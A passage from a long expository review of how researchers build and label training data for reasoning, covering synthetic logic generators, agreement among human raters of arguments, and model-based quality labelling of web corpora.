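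Training on made-up facts can also damage what a model already knows. Morishita and colleagues prevented this with an optimiser that keeps the parameters close to their original values. Without it, the trained models did worse than the untrained ones.

### When the label is right but the problem is easy

Even when a label is correct, a model may be able to find it without reasoning. *Certify What You Plant* (Juran, Kachler and Sileo, 2026) tests several datasets for such shortcuts. In the test set of ProofWriter, a collection of generated proofs, 96 per cent of the statements contradicted by the premises contain a negation, compared with 7 per cent of those that follow from the premises. Checking only for a negation separates the two groups with a balanced accuracy of 94.5 per cent.

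The stated length of a proof can also be misleading. Suppose a program builds a problem from one five-step proof, giving the fact a and the rules a → b, b → c, c → d, d → e and e → f, and asking whether f follows. A solver that may also merge two rules into one, such as a → b and b → c into a → c, has 42 possible proofs, and no step occurs in all of them. In Morishita and colleagues' second corpus, problems labelled five steps deep contain on average only two steps that every proof must include.

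Juran and colleagues could generate problems in which every planned step is necessary. But once they had balanced the negations, they found no clear difference in a small model's accuracy between training sets with few and many necessary steps. Mixing short and long proofs mattered more. In Morishita and colleagues' test, a model trained only on long proofs labeled half of the provable problems undecidable. Adding other kinds of logic problem also helped.

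With every training mixture, the models still answered that a conclusion followed after the researchers removed a premise that every proof of it needed. The training data contained examples made in the same way, so including invalid twins of valid arguments doesn't guarantee that a model learns to notice when a premise is missing.

### From proofs to puzzles

Researchers have extended the method to other tasks that a program can both generate and check. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) published more than 100 generators for algebra, graphs, logic, games and other subjects in *REASONING GYM*, and used them for reinforcement learning. Training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on algorithmic tasks raised its algebra score from 23.8 to 52.9 per cent, but training it on algebra lowered its score on visual pattern puzzles from 6.5 to 4.2 per cent. Training on generated mathematics problems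 raised the Qwen model's score on MATH, an outside benchmark, by 9.7 points, but raised a Llama model's by only 1.1.

*RLVE* (2025) scaled up to 400 generators that adjust the difficulty of their problems to the model. A model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on their problems gained an average of 3.37 points across six reasoning benchmarks. When its original training was continued instead, it gained 0.49 points with more than three times the computing power.

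The range of logical operators in the training proofs also matters. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, turned invalid twins into multiple-choice questions. Their program builds proofs of four conclusions, then breaks three of them by removing a premise or reversing part of one. They trained Qwen3-4B on five logics, starting with plain "if–then" rules and adding "and", "not", "or" and "all" in turn. The model's average on eight benchmarks, mostly in mathematics and science, rose from 49.4 per cent before training to a plateau of about 52 with "if–then" rules, and to 60 with the richest logic. Models trained on proofs up to 12 or 14 levels deep could handle longer ones, but were guessing by about three times that depth.

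Generators also have bugs. Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026), in *Reasoning Core*, confirmed serious defects in 13 of 105 Reasoning Gym tasks, including a checker that gave full marks to any answer that wasn't blank. Even correct reasoning steps can be poor training data. In their own collection of 50 generators, Sileo and colleagues added worked steps to tasks such as finding the shortest path through a graph. The steps correctly recorded a standard algorithm, but models trained on them did consistently worse than models trained on short answers alone. The researchers suggest that seeing how a whole problem fits together may transfer better than copying an algorithm's intermediate steps.

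### Depth, clutter and four kinds of reasoning

A problem can be hard because it takes many steps, or because the relevant facts are buried among others. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, varied the two separately in a study from May 2026. Their program generates small worlds of people who pass objects around and have fixed family relationships. Depth, from 1 to 10, counts the events that affect the object in question. Complexity, from 1 to 6, controls how many other people and exchanges surround it. Each world provides four families of task:

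- deduction, such as following the events to find who ends up with a red ball
- abduction, or working out a missing event or starting fact from what the model can see
- induction, or inferring a rule about family relationships from examples
- analogy, or finding how two people are related and applying the same relation to another person

Zhu and colleagues pretrained a small, 107-million-parameter model on the easy corner of this 60-cell grid. They then trained it by reinforcement learning with 15 recipes, each spreading 220,000 tasks over a different set of cells. A wrong answer received a reward of 0, a right answer received 0.2, and a right answer with the right steps received 1. Recipes that covered both depth and complexity gave broader gains than recipes that extended only one.

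Deduction and abduction tended to improve together, as did induction and analogy. Deduction and analogy were moderately linked, and the other three pairs only weakly. Every recipe trained all four families, so these links don't show that practising one family improves its partner. Deduction and abduction also both use the moving objects, while induction and analogy both use the family relationships, so we can't tell whether each pair shares a way of reasoning or just a set of facts.

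In cells that a recipe had not covered, abduction scores fell below their level before reinforcement learning, while the other three families kept about 50 to 70 per cent of their gains. A model about ten times larger still scored only 33.5 per cent on abduction, compared with 65.5 per cent on deduction. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, given three examples per question, scored 26.5 per cent on abduction and 82.7 per cent on deduction.

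Zhu and colleagues found that, under a fixed budget, mixing all difficulties from the start beat working from easy to hard. Their easy-to-hard schedule dropped the easier problems at each stage, and they suspect that the model forgot them. They ran each recipe only once, so differences of a few points may be noise. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that gradually deepening the proofs made training faster.

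### How much of everyday reasoning is left out

The main objection to all this data is that people seldom reason from premises they can take for granted. For example, a generator would correctly label this argument valid: every habit common among long-lived people prolongs life, drinking coffee is such a habit, and therefore drinking coffee prolongs life. The mistake is in the first premise, but the task never requires the model to question premises, only to accept them and work out what follows.

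Uncertain premises add to the problem. If an argument has five independent premises, each 90 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only 59 per cent. Relevance can also be a matter of degree. In a generated proof a premise is either needed or not, but the incomes of coffee drinkers bear on the coffee argument without settling it. In arguments like that one, someone has to judge how strong the support is.

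Generators can produce some tasks that go beyond ordinary deduction. Sileo and colleagues include tasks with probabilities and tasks in which rules have exceptions. For example, the rule "birds fly" might support the conclusion that Tweety, a bird, flies, until another premise adds that Tweety is a penguin. In ordinary deduction, a new premise never invalidates a proof. But the program still has to supply every exception and probability, while people usually have to think of them themselves.

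Some evidence suggests that the training still helps with real subjects. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on invented facts made models better at real questions that require combining several facts. The training data shared no facts with the tests, so memorised facts can't explain the gain. Morishita and colleagues' larger model learned to combine logic with common knowledge, such as the fact that a dancing woman must be moving. Its score on a test of abduction also rose from 84.0 to 95.7 per cent, a better result than Zhu and colleagues' small model would suggest.

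However, the effect of generated data depends on its type. In *Scaling the Scaling Logic* (2026), adding logic puzzles to mathematics training raised mathematics scores by an average of 3.0 to 3.7 points. Adding abstract visual puzzles to that mixture was associated with drops of 3.9 to 5.0 points on contest problems.

LogiQA gives the least encouraging result. Six years after Betz and colleagues found no effect on it, Sileo and colleagues mixed examples from their 50 generators into the training of a 3-billion-parameter model. Its LogiQA score rose from 46.8 to 47.8 per cent, but repeated runs typically differed by 0.6 or 0.7 points. The same training raised its score from 33.1 to 41.7 on DROP, whose questions often require finding and combining numbers in a passage. Learning to answer briefly may have helped, as with the CoQA scores in Cheng and colleagues' study, but it probably doesn't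 explain the whole gain, because another generated collection with short answers lowered the DROP score to 31.3. DROP, like the generators, supplies the facts that a model has to combine. Some LogiQA questions require finding an argument's unstated assumptions, and a model trained to work only from stated premises gets little practice at that.

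## Deciding what counts as good reasoning and who judges it

Outside mathematics and formal logic, people have to judge whether an argument is good, and they often disagree. Before labeling starts, a dataset builder must decide what the raters will look at, which faults count, and how to handle conflicting answers. A model trained on the labels will learn the raters' standard, including its blind spots.

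### Documents, arguments and steps

A label can apply to a whole document, one argument or one step. Document labels are quick to assign, but an essay with nine careful paragraphs and one terrible one gets a single label, whereas step labels show where the mistake is. For ProcessBench, a test of whether models can find errors, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had experts read 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems and mark the earliest wrong step. Because they stopped there, the experts didn't have to decide whether a later step that follows correctly from a mistake is also wrong. Few everyday arguments divide so neatly into steps. A newspaper column may open with its conclusion and never state a premise it depends on, so raters usually have to judge the argument as a whole.

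Raters also need to know which qualities to judge. Five cover most of what can go wrong:

- validity: whether the conclusion follows from the premises or, in an informal argument, how strongly they support it
- truth of the premises
- relevance: whether the premises bear on the conclusion at all
- completeness: whether the argument leaves out something that would change a reasonable reader's mind
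- calibration: whether the author is as confident as the evidence allows

An argument can do badly on several of these criteria and still reach a true conclusion, and a label based only on the outcome would mark it as good.

### Scoring an argument about speed cameras

Here is an invented argument: "In January the council put speed cameras on the 20 roads with the most crashes the year before. Crashes on those roads then fell from 240 a year to 160. This proves that the cameras prevent crashes."

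The trouble is how the council chose the roads. Suppose the town has 100 equally dangerous roads with an average of eight crashes a year each, and the numbers differ only by luck. The unluckiest 20 roads in any year will have had about 12 crashes each, or 240 in all. The next year we should expect about eight each, or 160, with or without cameras. A rater who knows this might fill in the rubric as follows:

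| Quality | Score (0 to 1) | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | 0.2 | Luck could explain the whole fall |
| Truth of the premises | 1 | The crash counts are correct |
| Relevance | 1 | A change in crashes bears directly on the claim |
| Completeness | 0.2 | No figures for roads without cameras, or for earlier years |
| Calibration | 0 | "Proves" is far too strong |

The average is 0.48, which makes a bad argument look middling. The builder needs a better rule for combining the scores, or a separate overall score. One omission also lowers two scores in the table, validity and completeness, and another rater might lower only one.

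Speed cameras may well prevent crashes, but the reasoning is bad even if the conclusion is true. Good reasoning can also lead to a false conclusion. If the council had drawn lots to put cameras on 20 of 40 dangerous roads, and crashes had fallen much further on those 20 than on the other 20, it would be reasonable to conclude that the cameras probably helped, even if the difference turned out to be luck.

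A yes-or-no question is quicker to answer than this rubric but loses most of the detail. A scale from 0 to 1 keeps more of it if all the raters mean the same thing by 0.5, so they need written descriptions of several points on the scale. Asking raters to name the flaw takes longer still, but it makes it possible to check the label. A rater who correctly objects that the council picked the worst roads may give the argument 0.2, and so may a rater who misses this mistake and objects that cameras are a way to raise money.

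### How far raters agree

Suppose two raters, A and B, label 100 arguments as good or bad:

| | B says good | B says bad |
|---|---|---|
| A says good | 40 | 15 |
| A says bad | 10 | 35 |

They agree on 75, but some of that agreement would happen by chance. A calls 55 arguments good and B calls 50 good. If they handed out labels at random at those rates, they would agree with probability 0.55 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.50. Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement, p_o, exceeds the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

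$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.75 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.50$$

Zero means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

In a simple model where half the arguments are good and the raters are equally accurate and make their mistakes independently, a kappa of 0.50 means that each rater is right about 85 per cent of the time. A majority of three would be right about 94 per cent of the time. Labels like these are good enough to train on in bulk, because the errors partly cancel out, but a single label is weak evidence about an argument.

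With only 100 arguments, the true kappa could plausibly be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.67. Kappa also depends on how many arguments the raters call good. If each rater calls only ten of the 100 good, and five of those are the same, they agree on 90 arguments, but kappa is just 0.44. Raters can also agree and both be wrong. If neither considers how the council chose its roads, they will agree that the camera argument is fine.

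Ordinary raters often agree much less than A and B. *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (2019) had ten crowd workers judge each argument by saying whether they would recommend that a friend use it unchanged in a speech, whatever their own opinion. It used a group of 600 workers who had been reliable on earlier tasks, and included test questions to check that they were reading. The average kappa between pairs was still only 0.12. Averaging over ten people makes the scores much more reliable. If we treat 0.12 as the correlation between two raters, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts a correlation of about 0.58 between the averages of two separate groups of ten.

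Experts do better with a more detailed scheme, but the gain is smaller than one might hope. In an earlier project, three experts scored online debate posts as low, medium or high on 15 qualities. *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (2020) reports their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that allows for several raters and ordered scales. It ranged from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality. These figures may overstate how well experts in general agree, because the project chose these three from seven candidates based on their agreement in a pilot study, according to *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (2024).

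The kind of text seems to affect agreement between raters more than the complexity of the instructions does. *Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment* (2020) notes that asking raters about recommending an argument to a friend was an extreme simplification, yet did not appear to improve agreement. *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (2020) compared crowd workers with experts and found an alpha of at most 0.21 on posts from debate forums, but up to 0.53 on posts from question-and-answer forums. Sarcasm was one cause of disagreement. One rater missed the irony in a post and called it very weak, while another thought the irony made it highly effective.

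Many of these ratings measure persuasiveness as well as sound reasoning. The camera argument is short, includes numbers and ends firmly, so many people might recommend it for a speech. A builder who wants labels for reasoning quality should not ask raters about persuasiveness, or should at least score it separately.

### Judging arguments when nobody knows the answer

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, tried a slower method on harder material in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. They deal with what they call conceptual questions, which have no answer anyone can look up and no accepted method for settling them, such as whether utilitarianism is the right moral theory. They think people can agree on the quality of an objection even when they disagree about the theory. For example, a utilitarian can grant that trolley problems raise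 a more central difficulty than cases involving infinite amounts of welfare.

Their dataset is called LMCA, for Language Model Conceptual Argumentation. By August 2026 it had 560 position texts, 1,461 arguments against them and 2,140 ratings, according to *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026). The topics include decision theory, philosophy and the risks of advanced AI. Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the arguments herself, and Caspar Oesterheld rated those 16. Raters give each argument, or critique, seven scores between 0 and 1:

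- centrality: how much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false
- strength: how far the critique refutes those claims
- correctness: how much of what the critique says is true
- clarity: whether a reader who makes an effort can pin down its meaning
- dead weight: how much of the text contributes nothing
- single issue: whether the critique sticks to one problem
- overall quality

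Centrality measures how much refuting the claim a critique attacks would lower the probability of the overall position, and strength measures how far the critique refutes that claim. Suppose someone argues that X and Y are each 50 per cent likely, independently, and that either would make Z true. Z is then 75 per cent likely. Refuting X would lower that to 50 per cent, a fall of one third, so a critique of X has a centrality of about one third. If the critique only halves the probability of X, its strength is 0.5 and Z falls to 62.5 per cent, a fall of one sixth, which is centrality times strength. Raters often can't say whether a critique is a strong attack on a minor point or a weak attack on a major one, so Cooper and colleagues compare only the product of the two scores.

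One of their examples concerns the claim that nobody can derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. The position being critiqued offers a counterexample: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave it overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise only reports what somebody believes, but Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave it 0.9. Another critique objects to the second premise, since calling all her beliefs true means endorsing her moral beliefs as well. The raters gave it 0.95, 1 and 1. Both critiques conclude that the counterexample fails, but only the second gives a good reason.

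To check the ratings, four people scored the same 52 critiques without seeing each other's scores, and two more people scored 43 and 23 of them. They then met for seven or eight hours to discuss their differences, and were told to change a score only for a reason, not just because others disagreed. On a weighted measure of error, the raters' first scores differed from the final group average by 0.08 to 0.13, their final scores by 0.06 to 0.07, and the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5 by 0.17. The comparison somewhat favours the humans because the target is their own average.

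Three large disagreements remained after the meetings. In one, the raters found each other's readings of the text implausible. In another, they disagreed about an intuition on whether someone born without legs is as unfree to walk as someone whose government had their legs removed. The third concerned a critique of a proposal to force every district to match the country's ethnic mix. The critique was that people have a right to choose where they live, and the raters couldn't agree on how much anyone making the proposal would already have taken this into account. Overall scores for that critique ranged from 0.13 to 0.70.

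### Model scores in August 2026

According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, an LMCA score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Even an ideal judge would not reach 100 because the human ratings are noisy. Cooper and colleagues estimate a ceiling of about 85, based on how much the experts agree with each other.

The Conceptual Reasoning Index combines LMCA, which counts for 60 per cent, with two other tests that count for 20 per cent each. ACCoRD checks whether a model's beliefs are consistent. For instance, a model should not rate "A and B" as more likely than A. DTBench is a set of 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory. A model that reached the ceiling on all three tests would have an index score of around 91.

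On 10 August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6 ± 2.1. The other two tests contribute at most 40 points, so Opus 5 scored at least 56 on LMCA. Cooper and colleagues judged the best LMCA scores to be well below the ceiling, and loosely expected models to start reaching it in about a year. Claude Fable 5 had already answered 98 per cent of DTBench questions correctly, leaving little room to measure further improvement.

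Training models on mathematics may not make them better at judging arguments. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models, with and without an extended "thinking" mode. The mode slightly helped some models and slightly hurt others. Their best guess was that developers had trained this thinking mainly on mathematics and code, and that it didn't carry over to philosophy. All the models had instructions to reason step by step, so the comparison shows only that the special training added little beyond that.

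### What training on LMCA would take

Cooper and colleagues built LMCA to evaluate models, and others have used it for the same purpose. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), for example, used 287 of LMCA's positions to test models after training. Using the ratings as training data would require several changes.

The builder would have to set some positions aside for testing, along with all their critiques. Splitting the critiques of a single position between training and testing would put much of the test material in the training data. Anyone who trained on the whole set would need a new test.

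It would also need many more ratings. A short critique takes 5 to 15 minutes to rate, so the existing 2,140 ratings took at least 180 hours and perhaps more than 500. That many ratings may be enough to fine-tune a judge. At ten minutes each, 100,000 ratings would take one person about nine years of full-time work, which is why most builders let a model do most of the labelling.

In the 2025 version, models had written about half of the critiques, and these were disproportionately weak, while the researchers' long ones were almost always strong. A model could therefore get good marks by recognising from its style who wrote a critique. To prevent this, experts could deliberately write some bad critiques in their usual style and rewrite some good ones to sound like a model.

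Finally, a model trained to predict scores learns to grade arguments but may not argue any better itself. To improve its arguments, the trainer could fine-tune it on the best critiques or reward it for writing new ones that score well. Cooper and colleagues report that a model can grade a new critique fairly accurately if it sees the rubric and three rated critiques of the same position, so a person would not always have to do the scoring. However, williawa (2026) opposes making models better at this in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, arguing that weakness at such reasoning is part of what keeps current AI systems safe.

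### Marking the mistake instead of grading the argument

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) takes nearly the opposite approach. It uses questions whose answers experts can establish, in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an artificial language based on formal logic. In each of its five collections, experts either confirmed that a long solution was correct or marked the specific errors in it. These judgments are easier to dispute than a score of 0.3 for a philosophical critique. If an expert marks a sentence as wrong about a drug's effect, a second expert can look it up, and a model can lose marks for pointing to a different sentence. Like LMCA, the collections are meant for testing, here to support research on how people or weaker models could supervise stronger ones. But the format would also suit training, since the labels identify what the model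 should fix.

Marking errors works less well when no single sentence is wrong. Some sentences in FindTheFlaws were marked "ambiguous". *Should we just be building more datasets?*, an essay that proposes training models on annotated errors from many fields, notes that it can be hard to tell a sound but clumsy claim from one that is technically true and sets up a later mistake. In the camera argument, an expert could mark the word "proves", but both crash counts are accurate and the real fault is the missing comparison. An error-marking scheme needs a way to record omissions, perhaps a note at the point where the missing evidence belongs.

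The essay also suggests labels for cases where a rater can tell that something has gone wrong without knowing where. For instance, someone who solves an equation for x can put the answer back into the equation, and if the two sides don't match, there is a mistake somewhere in the solution. Examples of such checks could teach a model to distrust a chain of plausible steps. The essay leaves open whether a model trained on annotated errors in several fields would get better at finding errors in a new field, but says this could be tested.

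### Whose standards the model learns

If Cooper's ratings became training data, a model would learn Cooper's standards, some of which are debatable. Under the LMCA rubric, appeals to authority add nothing to a critique's strength, so "most philosophers think this is false" scores zero unless an argument comes with it. That rule is sensible in a test of philosophical argument, but a model that applied it to medicine would ignore the consensus of doctors, which is often the best evidence a layperson has. When a position has several plausible readings, raters using the rubric should also lean towards the one on which the critique does worst. A different expert might prefer the most likely reading.

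The other raters' scores are somewhat reassuring. On 209 critiques that both rated, Oesterheld's scores differed from Cooper's first ones by 0.139 on the weighted measure, compared with 0.208 for GPT-5. But Oesterheld and Cooper work on the same team, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results. Raters from law, medicine and history would be a harder test of the rubric than more raters from AI safety.

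Experts also disagree most about the arguments where a label would be most useful. Rejecting a critique that makes no point doesn't require an expert, but Cooper and colleagues found strength scores hardest to pin down between about 0.2 and 0.8, where raters sometimes differed by up to 0.3 without being able to say why. Discussion brought most of the large gaps down to 0.3 or less, and the raters nearly agreed on the strength of one critique despite holding opposite views about its conclusion. However, the meetings took four to six people seven or eight hours, which is between half an hour and an hour of person-time for each of the 52 critiques, on top of the original ratings.

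Some researchers would rather keep disagreement between annotators than spend resources removing it. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) studies enthymemes, arguments that leave a premise or the conclusion unstated. Readers can fill the gap differently, and a single "correct" label would hide this range of interpretations. A builder could train a model to predict the share of raters who will call an argument good, such as seven in ten, instead of just labelling it good.

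However, some disagreements arise because a rater made a mistake. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) warns that these can be hard to tell from real differences in perspective, and recommends that builders publish every individual rating. Raters' written reasons would also help. Suppose eight raters in ten approve of the camera argument and two object to how the council chose its roads. A label of 0.8 would teach a model that the argument is probably sound. The builder would do better to show the objection to the other eight and ask them to rate the argument again.

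## Labelling a web-scale corpus by machine

A large web dataset can have more than 20 billion pages, far too many for people to rate. Dataset builders therefore let models do most of the work, usually in six steps:

1. Write a definition of each label.
2. Have a large model label a sample of pages.
3. Compare its labels with people's.
4. Train a small, cheap classifier on the large model's labels.
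5. Run the classifier over the whole corpus.
6. Audit the result.

Machine labelling works very well for identifying a page's subject. It is much less clear whether it can identify sound reasoning or only text written in a scholarly style.

### From one score to twelve labels

Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, popularised the procedure in 2024 with a dataset called FineWeb-Edu. Hugging Face's *FineWeb* describes the source, 15 trillion tokens of web text. Llama 3 70B gave a sample of pages scores from 0 to 5 for educational value, and Hugging Face trained a classifier to predict those scores. According to The Decoder's *Research shows that high quality education data is key to AI performance*, Hugging Face kept only text that scored at least 3. That left 1.3 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of the original.

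*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) reports that the classifier has about 110 million parameters and can read 512 tokens at a time, or roughly 400 words. A mistake further down a long page is unlikely to affect the page's score.

Educational pages don't necessarily contain much reasoning. *AttentionInfluence* (2025) compared FineWeb-Edu's classifier with a method that ranks text by the influence of certain parts of a model's attention mechanism. GPT-4o graded samples of 200 texts from the top fifth of each ranking. The samples scored about the same for education, but FineWeb-Edu's scored lower for reasoning. In mathematics and code, the attention-based method's texts were nearly twice as long, so GPT-4o may have partly rewarded length.

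*Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025) gives every page twelve labels instead of one score. The team, at the San Francisco company Essential AI, began with 248 billion pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They removed duplicates, non-English pages and obvious junk, which left 23.6 billion pages, or 24 trillion tokens. The labels cover a page's subject, its type (such as tutorial or news article), the kind of thinking it involves, its reasoning depth, its technical correctness, the education a reader needs, and faults introduced when the page was copied.

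Labelling all 23.6 billion pages with a large model would cost too much. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DataMan*, paid $13,858 to have GPT-4 label 35,700 documents, or about 39 cents each. At that price, the whole corpus would cost about $9 billion. Hojel and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B label 104.6 million pages, then trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to produce the same labels, written as short codes. The small model labelled 70 pages a second on each GPU, compared with 1.4 for the large one. It took about a week to label the whole corpus on 512 GPUs, or roughly 90,000 GPU-hours. The large model would have needed about a year on the same GPUs.

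Both models received the full text of pages up to 30,000 characters long. For longer pages, they received three extracts of 10,000 characters each, from the beginning, middle and end. These extracts are usually enough to identify the subject, but they can miss the part where a long argument goes wrong.

### What the two reasoning labels mean

Hojel and colleagues based reasoning depth and technical correctness on labels from an earlier dataset, NaturalReasoning. Each has five levels, defined almost word for word as follows:

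| Level | Reasoning depth: the page contains... | Technical correctness: the page shows... |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | **No reasoning:** facts, but no evidence of reasoning about them | **Technically flawed:** significant errors or inaccuracies that undermine the validity of the contents |
| 2 | **Basic:** basic analysis, with minimal explanation and summarization | **Partially correct:** some correctness, but with flaws, omissions, or errors in calculation or terminology; generally understandable |
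| 3 | **Intermediate:** some logical steps that connect ideas, and structured thinking, but no deep examples of either | **Mostly correct:** technical correctness, with minor flaws, omissions, incomplete explanations or other small issues |
| 4 | **Advanced:** multi-step reasoning, and thorough analysis with well-developed explanations | **Highly correct:** precise definitions, clear and accurate explanations, and a strong command of the material, with minimal errors at most |
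| 5 | **Exceptional:** novel abstractions, theoretical frameworks, long chains of thought, original insights, or proofs | **Exceptionally correct:** formal proofs, flawless technical content, precise calculations, and mastery of the material |

A page with too little content to judge gets the label "indeterminate".

Reasoning depth measures how much reasoning a page contains, and none of its levels requires the reasoning to be valid. Suppose somebody expands the argument about speed cameras into a ten-page report that discusses traffic, weather and the age of drivers, but never mentions that the council chose the roads after an unusually bad year. The report could get "advanced", while a two-sentence comment pointing out the omission might get only "basic", although its reasoning is better.

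Technical correctness comes closer to measuring soundness, since an invalid step in a proof is a technical error. But the label also covers definitions, terminology and calculations, all of which the camera report could get right. The descriptions of the top two levels include precise definitions, command of the material and formal proofs, which a model can partly recognise from how a text looks.

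More detailed instructions help with consistency but don't remove this problem. In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) wrote about 8,000 words of instructions for 18 labels, including one for logical reasoning. The instructions explain how to tell an argument from a list of practical steps. They also use counts of verbal and structural cues per thousand tokens. If the cues include words such as "therefore", a bad argument can easily have as many as a good one.

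### Who checked the labels

Hojel and colleagues mostly checked their labels against those from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used a lenient form of kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. Each model could give a page one or two labels per category, and any label in common counted as agreement. On randomly chosen pages, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 0.67 for reasoning depth and 0.52 for technical correctness, its lowest score in the twelve categories. The small classifier, which was trained on the larger model's labels, scored higher on both, at 0.87 and 0.72.

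The 0.87 looks better than it is. The researchers report 98 per cent agreement between the small classifier and the two models, but 89 per cent would be expected by chance. Chance agreement that high suggests that most pages get the same few labels, so a random sample reveals little about how the classifier handles the rare, carefully reasoned pages that a builder wants. On a sample weighted towards science and technology, its kappa for reasoning depth was 0.76.

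Six people also labelled 1,150 pages, with three people on each half. They judged subject, page type, education level and reasoning depth, but not technical correctness. Averaged over the four categories, kappa ranged from 0.38 to 0.54 between pairs of people, and from 0.48 to 0.74 between a person and either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or DeepSeek-V3. Kappa between the two models was 0.81. Every person agreed more with the models than with the other people, and Hojel and colleagues take this as a reason to use models as the reference.

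That argument is fair for subject labels but weaker for reasoning. Most people can tell chemistry from cookery, so easy agreement on subject could raise the averages and hide poor agreement on reasoning depth. A consistent judge will also tend to agree with erratic raters more than they agree with each other, even if the judge and the raters all overrate scholarly prose.

Other projects did less human checking. Peng and colleagues reported over 95 per cent agreement between GPT-4 and the majority of five people, but on only 20 documents, ten clearly good and ten clearly bad. Such easy cases don't show how a model treats a polished bad argument. Idahl and colleagues compared their labels only with Gemini 3 Pro's, and acknowledged that the models may share errors that people would have noticed.

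Subject labels are easier to check. Hojel and colleagues picked 42 mathematics websites by hand and found that their small classifier labelled 97.6 per cent of the pages from them as mathematics, compared with about 0.5 per cent of the whole corpus. A builder can't easily make a similar list for sound reasoning, because a website usually keeps to its subject but may publish both good and bad arguments.

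### The mathematics experiment

To test whether the labels select useful training text, Hojel and colleagues trained a model with 2.3 billion parameters on 320 billion tokens of DCLM-baseline, a general web dataset whose makers used a classifier to find text resembling instructions and simple explanations. They then trained copies of the model for 80 billion more tokens, each copy on a different dataset.

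Their main mathematics set, Top Math, contains 19.8 million pages. To qualify, a page had to meet four conditions:

- its main subject was mathematics
- its type was on an approved list, which included tutorials, forums and personal blogs
- its reasoning depth was "basic" or higher
- its technical correctness was "highly correct" or "exceptionally correct"

The strongest rival was FineMath 3+, whose makers used a classifier trained specially for mathematics and software that preserves formulas when it copies a page. Scores in per cent:

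| Data for the last 80 billion tokens | GSM8K (school word problems) | MATH (contest problems) | MMLU-Math (multiple choice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM-baseline | 4.8 | 4.4 | 27.0 |
| OpenWebMath | 14.6 | 9.3 | 29.9 |
| Essential-Web, Top Math | 21.3 | 11.0 | 30.5 |
| Essential-Web, subject label plus FineMath's classifier | 22.4 | 11.5 | 30.9 |
| FineMath 3+ | 26.4 | 11.7 | 32.3 |

Top Math did far better than DCLM-baseline and came fairly close to FineMath, without any special tools for mathematics. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning depth, because the filter combined it with three other labels. The reasoning-depth condition was also weak, excluding only pages with no reasoning or no clear label. Much of the gain over DCLM-baseline could come from the subject alone, since training on 80 billion tokens of mathematics should make a model better at it. The published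 comparison doesn't include a random selection of pages labelled "mathematics", which would have shown how much the other labels added.

The dataset in the fourth row of the table provides a partial check, because it was made by ranking all the mathematics pages with FineMath's classifier instead of using the labels for reasoning depth and technical correctness. It scored about one point higher than Top Math on GSM8K, which is within the margin of error. The reasoning and correctness labels, combined with page type, therefore seem to have worked about as well as a score designed for mathematics teaching.

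In medicine, a similar filter on its own scored 29.5 per cent on one standard test, slightly below DCLM-baseline's 31.0. Adding DCLM's classifier to the filter raised the score to 39.2, so the labels evidently did not capture something that the cruder classifier could detect.

In *Meta-rater*, Zhuang, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested a reasoning label by itself. Llama 3.3 70B rated 500,000 texts for the depth of their reasoning, and a small classifier learned to copy the ratings. They used the classifier's ratings to choose 30 billion tokens of training text for a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Its average on eight benchmarks was 1.50 points higher than with randomly chosen text. Choosing by other labels gained more, with 2.11 points for readability, 1.98 for FineWeb-Edu's score and 1.90 for cleanliness. However, the benchmarks mostly test knowledge, common sense and reading, so they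 may undervalue text that is rich in reasoning.

### Text that calls for reasoning

A text can also be useful because it gives the reader something to work out. *Reasoning Required?*, a dataset published in April 2025 by the Hugging Face user davanstrien (2025), contains 5,000 texts from FineWeb-Edu, each scored from 0 to 4 for the complexity of the reasoning it calls for. Each entry also lists the subject, the types of reasoning involved and some example questions. A small classifier trained on the scores can search for more texts that call for complex reasoning.

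davanstrien wanted to find ordinary writing that a model could turn into reasoning exercises outside mathematics, science and code. The score measures how much reasoning a text calls for, not whether its reasoning is good. The camera report could deserve a high score because finding the mistake takes some thought. That makes it good material for an exercise, but a model that learned to imitate the report would learn the mistake. The 5,000 texts had also already passed FineWeb-Edu's filter, so the classifier may be less reliable on the messier pages that the filter rejected.

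### When good pages are rare

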